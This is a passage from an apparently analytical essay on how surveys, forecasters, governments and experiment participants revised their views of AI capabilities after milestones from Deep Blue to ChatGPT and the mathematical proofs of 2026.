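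A YouGov question from November 5, *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), could serve as a baseline for Americans' attitudes. YouGov asked it after the Navier–Stokes announcement and before the Riemann proof. If YouGov repeats it in the same words, any change in the answers could reflect the Riemann proof, Anthropic's share sale or other events in between.

Some forecasters had already revised their predictions because of AI's progress in mathematics, but two weeks is very little time for public opinion to visibly change. Public concern about AI, as measured by Pew Research Center, had also barely moved two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

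## Do specialists and governments respond to the same events as the public?

Specialists have more to react to than the public does, because they read papers, try systems before release and study measurements that never make the news. Even so, most AI researchers brought their forecasts forward only after ChatGPT, in roughly the same months that the public grew more worried. A smaller group of regular forecasters did so earlier. In the autumn of 2026, several well-known specialists changed their minds sharply, while American polls hardly changed. The evidence on researchers is fairly good, because one team surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the evidence on officials is mostly dates and speeches.

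### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led all three surveys. She and her colleagues asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences to estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

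Each respondent gave three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The team fitted a curve through each person's points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Researchers who took part | Where they had published | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | two conferences | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | about 700 | the same two conferences | 2060 |
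| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | five conferences and a journal | 2047 |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which 21% of the 1,634 invited researchers answered. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second survey, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the third, in which 1,714 people answered this question. (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059 for the second survey, which the team later recalculated as 2060.)

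GPT-3, which most of the public missed, came out between the first two surveys and doesn't seem to have moved researchers much either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that AI researchers surveyed in late 2019, about half a year before GPT-3, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey two years after GPT-3 gave the same date. The match is partly luck, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions. But they also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and that group's date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be chance in so small a group.

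The date then moved thirteen years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and two widely publicized letters about AI's dangers all came out in that period, so the surveys can't show which of them mattered. The 2023 survey also drew respondents from more conferences, but the team found that this had no notable effect on the answers.

The year 2047 deserves little weight, because the wording of the question affects such dates more than any AI system has. In 2023, respondents put even odds 17 years away when asked to name the year for a given probability, but 34 years away when asked to name the probability for a given year. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, which sounds nearly the same, the answer was 2116. The shift between surveys is more trustworthy than either date, because the team combined the wordings in the same way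 each time and the date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), adds that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be over-represented in such surveys.

Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. In both 2022 and 2023 they forecast dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. On average the dates moved one year earlier, though eleven moved later. Most of the tasks were less than ten years off, so their dates had less room to move, but the difference is large even in proportion. The thirteen-year shift in the overall forecast was about a third of the time that had seemed to remain in 2022, while one year is about a tenth of ten. Researchers who had learned specific things from ChatGPT would presumably have revised specific forecasts. I think they were responding to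 a general impression that AI was moving faster, much as a newspaper reader might have that year.

AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were badly off. In 2023 they expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months later. Researchers had not always kept up with products in their own field either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in 2022 they still thought AI couldn't write simple Python code, although GitHub had put Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3, on general sale that June.

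### Forecasters moved before researchers

According to the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026), the predicted date for general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who submits one, fell from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026. Another newsletter from that month, *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), gives July 2033, so the recent figure is reliable only to within a few years.

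Roser noted in a February 2023 Our World in Data article that the Metaculus date had come forward by about a decade in the spring of 2022, before the ChatGPT launch that *AGI Timelines* marks as a turning point. That spring, Google published a paper on a large language model called PaLM, DeepMind published one on a program that could do hundreds of different tasks, and OpenAI showed a new image generator to a limited group. The public could not freely use any of them. Researchers answered Grace's second survey a few months later, and their date had barely changed since 2016.

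Metaculus users can revise a forecast on the day a paper appears, and many of them follow AI as a hobby. A researcher who works on one narrow problem may go years without thinking about dates until they receive a survey. Metaculus users also choose to take part, so some of the fall in the site's forecasts may come from new, more excitable members.

The best direct comparison of specialists with the public comes from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. In the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked panelists how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The scale ranked credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

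| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when AI will manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI's effect on the U.S. over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Over those nine months, the specialists raised their estimates, while the public barely raised theirs. The changes were small, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Still, Todd's scoring of recent forecasts suggests the specialists were right to raise their estimates. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI's progress the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

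The panel's dates for human-level AI look surprisingly late. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. From these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. Researchers in 2023 had put the 50% date at 2047 for a harder standard that included physical work. The most likely explanation is that the two teams asked different people different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that such AI exists, which is a prediction about other panelists. The institute had already had to correct its first report over a similar misunderstanding, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

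The public has sometimes expected more of AI than specialists have. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh asked experts and non-experts when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The non-experts had come to the survey through an online article about Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players. Their median date was 2039, well before the experts', according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). These readers were not typical of the public, but the American adults whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018 also expected such machines early. Many people may have expected humanlike machines all along, without thinking about it much. If so, specialists had to revise their expectations more than the public did after ChatGPT, which would help explain why the public's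 feelings changed more visibly than its beliefs.

### Three changes of mind in 2023

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After an early version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as what the world record was for crossing the English Channel on foot. GPT-3 gave serious answers, and he judged that it had no idea how clueless it was. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and he listed chess, Go, translation and then conversation as the steps that had led to this.

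Hofstadter had tested GPT-3 with questions he chose himself and had come away reassured. Hands-on access can therefore lower a person's opinion of a system as easily as raise it, as IBM's hospital customers found with Watson. A run of successes with no obvious end, followed by a better model, seems to have changed Hofstadter's mind.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose departure from Google made news in May 2023, told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. His technical reason was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it at once by exchanging their parameters, which brains can't do. He also mentioned that PaLM could explain why a joke is funny, so part of his evidence came from a Google system that the public couldn't use.

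Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He has said his view changed in the months after ChatGPT came out.

These three are famous partly because they changed their minds, and specialists who didn't received less press coverage. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and continued to dismiss the idea that AI threatened humanity.

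### November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes its forecasts often enough to show what changes them. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, put his median for the arrival of advanced AI at 2028 in April 2025, at the end of 2029 that August, and at December 2030 by January 2026. His reason for the later dates was that progress was running somewhat behind the group's published scenario. His forecast moved later in the same year that ChatGPT use among Americans was rising fast.

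Forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed the dates only slightly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected an AI better than the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

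Lifland and colleagues name a report by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, as the biggest cause. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The report gave people nothing to watch or try, and probably few outside the field have heard of it.

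Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, announced a similar change of mind three days later, having revised his views over the previous three months. He had once put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 60% (Limitless Podcast), and earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR and the companies' own figures, but also gives a lot of weight to mathematics.

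The obvious objection, which Patel takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and often value a proof mainly for its ideas, while AI companies want a method that works, so working through thousands of well-defined problems suits them very well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he explains that he still thinks models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. His argument about AI research is good, but it assumes that most of that work can be divided into well-defined problems.

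Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*. These revisions are not independent. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, for help with his essay, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects a series of people reconsidering after the same METR report. If METR overestimated the acceleration, all of these revisions may be wrong.

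Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gives about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 (Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In an earlier episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the guests, including Erdil, argued that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower, and that smarter machines will likewise be one part of a larger change. If that title roughly reflected Erdil's forecast, even he now expects AGI sooner than he did then, though a podcast title is weak evidence of a forecast.

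Worry among researchers at large now looks more like the public's. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better.

### What governments reacted to in 2023

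Governments moved quickly after ChatGPT, and on several fronts.

| Date in 2023 | What officials did |
|---|---|
| March 31 | Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy; the service returned four weeks later |
| April 11 | China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which took effect in August |
| May 4 | The White House met the heads of leading AI companies |
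| May 16 | A U.S. Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman |
| June 14 | The European Parliament added duties for makers of general-purpose models to its draft AI Act |
| July 21 | Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| October 30 | President Biden signed an executive order on AI |
| November 1–2 | Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |

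Some officials reacted to the technology itself, much as the public did. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken in a computer-made copy of his voice. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard that a few seconds of speech were enough to clone a voice. Italy and China were responding to a product their citizens were using or trying to use.

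It is harder to show that public concern drove the steps in the table. Most of them came before August 2023, when Pew recorded its jump to 52%, though senators also hear from voters in ways other than polls. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, when public concern was about as high as it had been when Biden signed it, so the change of president explains the reversal and public opinion does not.

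Researchers' warnings influenced policy more visibly, especially in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded to the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction by saying that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and a week later he announced the summit. The discussions at Bletchley Park covered the subjects of the warnings, such as loss of control over the most advanced models. Biden's order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that came from specialists and that pollsters had not asked voters about. Public attention probably made it possible for governments to act, as it had in South Korea after AlphaGo, while specialists supplied much of the content of the policies.

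The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The version that member governments agreed to on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, already covered general-purpose AI. Officials had been working on that passage for about a year, so in this case they were ahead of the public. ChatGPT changed how much the European Parliament wanted to add to the law.

In September 2026, specialists' warnings again came before reports of public concern. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported on September 10 that the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Six days later, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. A single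 poll can't show that the warnings had changed anyone's mind. On September 30, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee (AI Futures Project). His most recent published forecast gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but six weeks later he thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

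## Which features of a demonstration make people revise their view of what AI can do?

People seem to revise their view of AI most when they see a system do many different things that they can judge for themselves. A contest with a famous opponent draws attention, but there is no good evidence that it changes public beliefs about anything beyond the game. The six milestones support only part of this answer, because pollsters measured beliefs about AI's capabilities before and after just one of them. The rest comes from experiments, most of which had a few hundred online participants and used language models instead of game-playing machines.

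### The six cases side by side

The first seven rows of the table describe the demonstrations, and the last three describe how the American public responded, except where a cell names another country. The entries are judgments based on the evidence already described, and "no data" means no usable poll was found.

| | Deep Blue | Watson | AlphaGo | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | Proofs of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
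| Hands-on access | no | no | no | developers only | yes | no |
| Task the viewer can judge | chess players only | yes | Go players only | yes | yes | no |
| Breadth of ability | one game | many subjects, one format | one game | broad | broad | narrow as reported |
| Human-like language | no | short answers | no | yes | yes | no |
| Live contest with a known person | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
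| Easy way to explain it away | yes: calculation | yes: lookup | partly: only plays Go | yes: "mindless" text | partly: makes silly errors | partly: a person guided it |
| Personal stake | low | low | national pride in Korea | low for most | jobs, schoolwork | low for most |
| Attention | high | high but brief | high in Korea | low outside technology | high and lasting | press coverage, no poll |
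| Capability beliefs | no data | no data | no data | no data | probably rose | no data |
| Attitudes | no data | no data | no data | no data | more concern | no clear change after the first proof |

Some of these entries could reasonably be different. The proofs get a "no" for access even though anyone can use a public version of Claude, because no one could tell from an ordinary conversation with it whether it was able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Watson's personal stake is rated "low", but it was arguably higher for people who answer customers' questions for a living.

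The tone of social media posts can't fill the gaps in the last row, because software can score it the same for a popular use of AI and a hated one. Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols (2024), in *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?*, collected Facebook and Reddit posts about seven uses of AI, from the day each made news until May 2022. They found 4,761 about Watson's quiz win and 27,759 about AlphaGo's match, though both sites had grown a great deal between 2011 and 2016. On a scale from −1 to 1, software rated the tone of the Watson posts at 0.12 and the AlphaGo posts at 0.10, both slightly positive. It also gave 0.12 to posts about the algorithm that set British pupils' exam grades in 2020, which students protested against in the streets, though many of those posts celebrated its withdrawal.

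Their analysis of news coverage, which used ten articles per case, is more useful. Most of the Watson articles praised the machine, then quickly turned to its errors and limits. The AlphaGo articles also stressed that the program was fallible. So readers usually learned of a reason to discount the win in the same article that reported it.

### What the cases can separate

The table contains six of the 128 possible combinations of seven features that a demonstration either has or lacks, which is too few for any statistical method to separate the features' effects. But a single counterexample can show that a feature isn't necessary or sufficient for attention. ChatGPT reached most Americans without a contest, so a contest isn't necessary. GPT-3 wrote fluent prose on almost any subject and few people noticed, so breadth and human-like language aren't sufficient.

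The features also occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The public couldn't use the machines in any of the three contests, so we don't know how viewers would have reacted if they could have played Deep Blue at home the next day. GPT-3 and ChatGPT were the only broad systems and also the only ones that wrote like people, so we can't tell from these cases whether people respond to the range of tasks or to the prose. ChatGPT was the only one of the six with open access, and the only one in which the general public had a strong personal stake.

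The image generators of 2022 gave millions of people hands-on access to a system that didn't converse. Yet general interest in AI didn't rise until ChatGPT came out, which suggests that access without conversation doesn't create a surge. The evidence is only suggestive, because the generators had far fewer users than ChatGPT soon did, and many people may have thought of them as art tools rather than AI.

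The cases don't show which features of a demonstration change people's beliefs about what AI can do. Five of the six cells in the row for those beliefs are empty, and the sixth relies on Jones and Skiena's comparison of two samples that were recruited differently.

### How far a single answer carries

Someone who sees an AI answer one question has to guess what else it could answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from two standard test collections covering 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature, and the survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

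For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues then trained a program on the answers to predict when people would. It predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change what people expect of a model in arithmetic, but that a mistake in chemistry would change what they expect on a question about metabolism. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which matches the pattern in the survey.

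This makes the reaction to Deep Blue look ordinary. A viewer who concluded that computers had mastered chess, but drew no conclusion about writing or medicine, was generalizing from one success as most people do. This may also help explain why Watson's answer of Toronto got so much more discussion than the dozens of clues it answered correctly.

Impressions of an AI can spread further across tasks when people see many of its answers. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people each completed 30 trials with an AI system that helped with several kinds of task. Their experience on one task affected how accurate they expected the AI to be on the next, even when the tasks were unrelated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports something similar. People expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and continued to do so after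 seeing that they weren't. The most likely way to reconcile this with Vafa and colleagues is that a single answer carries very little information, while a series of answers builds a general reputation.

The 240 participants also changed their minds more slowly than the evidence justified. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be good at a task, and right 90% of the time, or poor at it, and right 50% of the time. After five straight correct answers, that person should be 95% sure the AI is good. Someone who under-reacts might be only 75% sure, and would need many more correct answers to reach 95%.

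If this is how people learn, breadth and repetition do much of the work. A viewer of the Deep Blue match saw six games of chess, which is repeated evidence about one ability. Someone who spent an evening with ChatGPT might have seen forty answers about cooking, tax, poetry and their own homework. No one answer need have been as impressive as beating Kasparov. (The forty answers would still not show whether ChatGPT was good at everything, only that its abilities were not confined to one subject.)

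### Hard for people, easy for the machine

When people judge each other, success on a hard task is a good sign that someone can do easier ones. A student who solves the hardest problem on a mathematics exam can almost certainly solve the easiest. Kasparov and Hofstadter both reasoned this way about chess.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to do worse on problems that humans find harder. They measured the difficulty of 414 school mathematics problems by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it. The correct prediction was therefore the same chance of success on every problem. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results instead expected it to do worse on the harder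 ones. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of 222 others who predicted a person's results.

Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their predictions for another. They lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. This was a mistake because easy and hard problems were equally informative about ChatGPT, though it would have been sensible when judging a student.

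The mistake can lead people to use AI for the wrong tasks. In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of both. Participants spent 60 rounds choosing a person or the AI and seeing the result, then decided who would do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the AI only the hard problems would produce about 14 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13 for giving it everything and 10 for giving everything to people. Participants who gave the AI everything had seen it do nearly three times as well as people on the hard problems, and seem to have concluded that it was also better at the easy ones.

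Presentation affected how many participants gave the AI everything. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% did so, compared with 15% when it appeared as a neutral "black box." The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the true difference could be a good deal smaller.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes another form of the problem, in which people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. Each of its 24 tasks has an easy and a difficult version, such as naming the color made by mixing white and black or by mixing six colors. Someone who has seen an AI save an hour on a difficult job can easily forget that typing the request for a simple one may take longer than doing it.

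The same way of thinking can make people too harsh. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a chatbot that gives parents advice. Most of its answers were highly useful, but they showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that were equally useless and contained either an understandable or a bizarre mistake. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake and advice on baby food is a bizarre one. Bizarre mistakes lowered parents' opinion of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than understandable ones did. Afterward, 39% of the parents who had seen bizarre mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others.

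However, a later experiment found much less of this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves on a diagram that would pay them 50 cents if it came out right. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. Participants bid 23 cents after seeing failures on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

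Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, and suggest that people may tolerate strange errors as long as the pattern is easy to see. That seems right for their study, where the failures fell at one end of the scale. It applies less well to Watson, because viewers saw one absurd answer and couldn't tell what kind of clue would produce another. Failures on easy diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than failures on hard ones did. The bids also suggest that participants under-reacted. Raising the failure rate from 10% to 50% cut the expected payment by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents.

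### Telling people, or letting them try

Most people heard about the six milestones rather than seeing them firsthand. Experiments suggest that hearing about AI can change opinions, but that dates and forecasts are not very effective at this. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes a survey experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American participants. Menon and Zhang told three groups that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. The groups given earlier dates were generally no more concerned about losing jobs than those given later ones. Together, the three messages raised concern about unemployment, but not support for any policy.

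UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the message about 2060 significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because it was the one people found believable. If so, a forecast can be too dramatic to worry people. Participants read the messages in March 2024, and the one about 2030 might seem less far-fetched now.

Specific information about familiar work seems to change people's views more. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told some German tax firms how far machines could automate certain jobs. Those firms raised their estimates for those jobs and for related ones the message hadn't mentioned. Firms told about tax advisers and auditors, for instance, also raised their estimates for tax clerks. Vafa and colleagues found the same kind of limited generalization, and tax advisers knew the work well enough to make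 it.

Specialists in AI itself were harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of work in the field rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their answers significantly, probably because these people had already heard most of what a short reading could cover.

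For the general public, the content of a text matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read that the systems "think" and "make decisions," and half read neutral versions. All were asked, among other things, whether AI would equal human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it was good for society. The wording made little or no difference to their answers. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks, and their views changed substantially.

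Hou and colleagues measured opinions right after the reading, so they can't rule out that years of such language could slowly change them. But their result makes it harder to believe that Deep Blue's engineers could have changed public beliefs just by calling their machine intelligent.

Letting people use AI changes how they feel about it, at least for a while. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve an email, judge which of two texts was more persuasive and answer questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit them and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The group was also 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or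 to want the government to limit some uses, but was no more worried about their own jobs.

This is the only randomized test of hands-on access among the studies described here. It probably understates the effect on a complete beginner, since everyone already had an account, though 23% said they never used it. Its main drawback here is that it measured attitudes and job worries, not beliefs about what ChatGPT could do. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) comes closer to measuring those beliefs. After working with AI on research design, participants raised their average rating of its helpfulness from 3.25 to 3.57 and found that the work took less effort than they had expected. The study compared the same people before and after, with no group that went without AI.

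Longer use of AI may make people more worried about their jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Those who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Among workers in similar occupations, every ten extra hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The most fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while the least fearful were more likely to use it for writing.

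These are correlations, and people who already feared for their jobs may have started using AI to keep up. Still, Hartley and colleagues' preferred explanation is plausible: someone who watches AI do the central part of their job learns something about it that a person using it to polish emails does not. This also fits Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, in which most tasks were similar to polishing emails and took about half an hour. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, a summary of that experiment, warns that worry about jobs may rise as AI improves. Indeed Hiring Lab found that American users of AI expected it to replace about 5 percentage points more jobs than non-users did, but there was no such gap in Japan.

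### Was ChatGPT only useful?

The main objection to this account is that ChatGPT may have differed from the other milestones because it was useful. On this view, people adopted it for the same reason they adopted search engines and spreadsheets, and any change in their beliefs about AI was a by-product. Deep Blue only played chess, so it had no practical use for most people.

Usefulness surely explains much of the lasting attention. Americans' use of ChatGPT kept growing long after the novelty wore off, and people don't keep returning to a program only because it once surprised them.

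Opinion of AI got worse as ChatGPT use spread, so usefulness doesn't explain the change in attitudes. Haslberger and colleagues finished collecting answers for their British experiment on July 28, 2023, and found that using ChatGPT made people feel better about AI. Three days later, Pew began the survey that recorded the jump in American concern. The two countries may differ, but the simplest reading is that use made people somewhat more favorable while something else, probably what they were hearing about AI, made far more of them concerned.

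Usefulness has a poor record of changing beliefs about AI on its own. Text-scanning software was useful, but people stopped thinking of it as AI. ChatGPT differed because, to be useful to someone, it had to do a task that the person had chosen and could judge. Someone who asked it for a letter to a landlord and read the result was also testing whether a machine could write one. Usefulness may therefore not be a separate explanation for why people revised their view of what AI can do, since much of the persuading happened through use.

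To separate the two, researchers could have some people use a chatbot on their own tasks, others watch recordings of those sessions, and a third group read written descriptions of them. They would then ask everyone which other tasks the system could do. If usefulness matters in itself, the first group's answers should differ from the second's. Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a partly similar design, which compares expert forecasts with personal encounters with AI among 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. However, it examines support for social policy rather than beliefs about what AI can do.

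Comparing users with non-users doesn't show whether using AI changes people's opinion of it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that most people who had never used generative AI had a negative opinion of its abilities, while users overwhelmingly had a positive one. But 93% of the participants were users, which left few non-users to compare them with, and people who already thought little of AI had a reason not to try it.

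### Reading understanding into fluent text

People can also conclude too much from a demonstration. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version, which imitated a psychotherapist, searched each sentence for keywords and rearranged the words by fixed rules. If someone typed that they were unhappy, the reply might be a question about how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum thought that people would stop being impressed once the rules were explained. Yet he later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, began talking to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

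The tendency to see understanding behind fluent text is now called the ELIZA effect. ELIZA is a useful addition to the six milestones because it combined hands-on access and human-like language with almost no ability. People confided in it anyway, so those two features are not enough to give people accurate beliefs.

*Position* (2024), a critique of exaggerated claims about AI, draws on psychological research to explain why people understand machines in human terms. When people don't understand something, they use what they know best, other people, as a guide. They also like to feel that they understand the things around them, and explaining something in human terms quickly gives them that feeling. AI specialists are susceptible too, since their work puts them under pressure to seem competent about machines that even they find opaque.

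In one experiment, people expected a program that writes like a person to also make choices like a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants tried to predict which options the language model GPT-4o would choose when it made decisions on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 20% thought that some AI systems were already sentient (able to feel), and 10% thought that ChatGPT was, according to *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary*. Careless answers could account for part of the 10%. But respondents' median estimate of the time until AI had general intelligence was only two years, which suggests that many of them thought highly of the systems they knew.

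Public discussion does little to correct this. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health from the two years after ChatGPT's release, and rarely found an explanation that these systems generate new text by probability instead of looking up stored facts. Deep Blue's audience constantly heard that it won by calculation, which encouraged people to discount the machine. ChatGPT's users have seldom heard a comparable explanation. Fluent text therefore makes the AI effect less likely and the ELIZA effect more likely.

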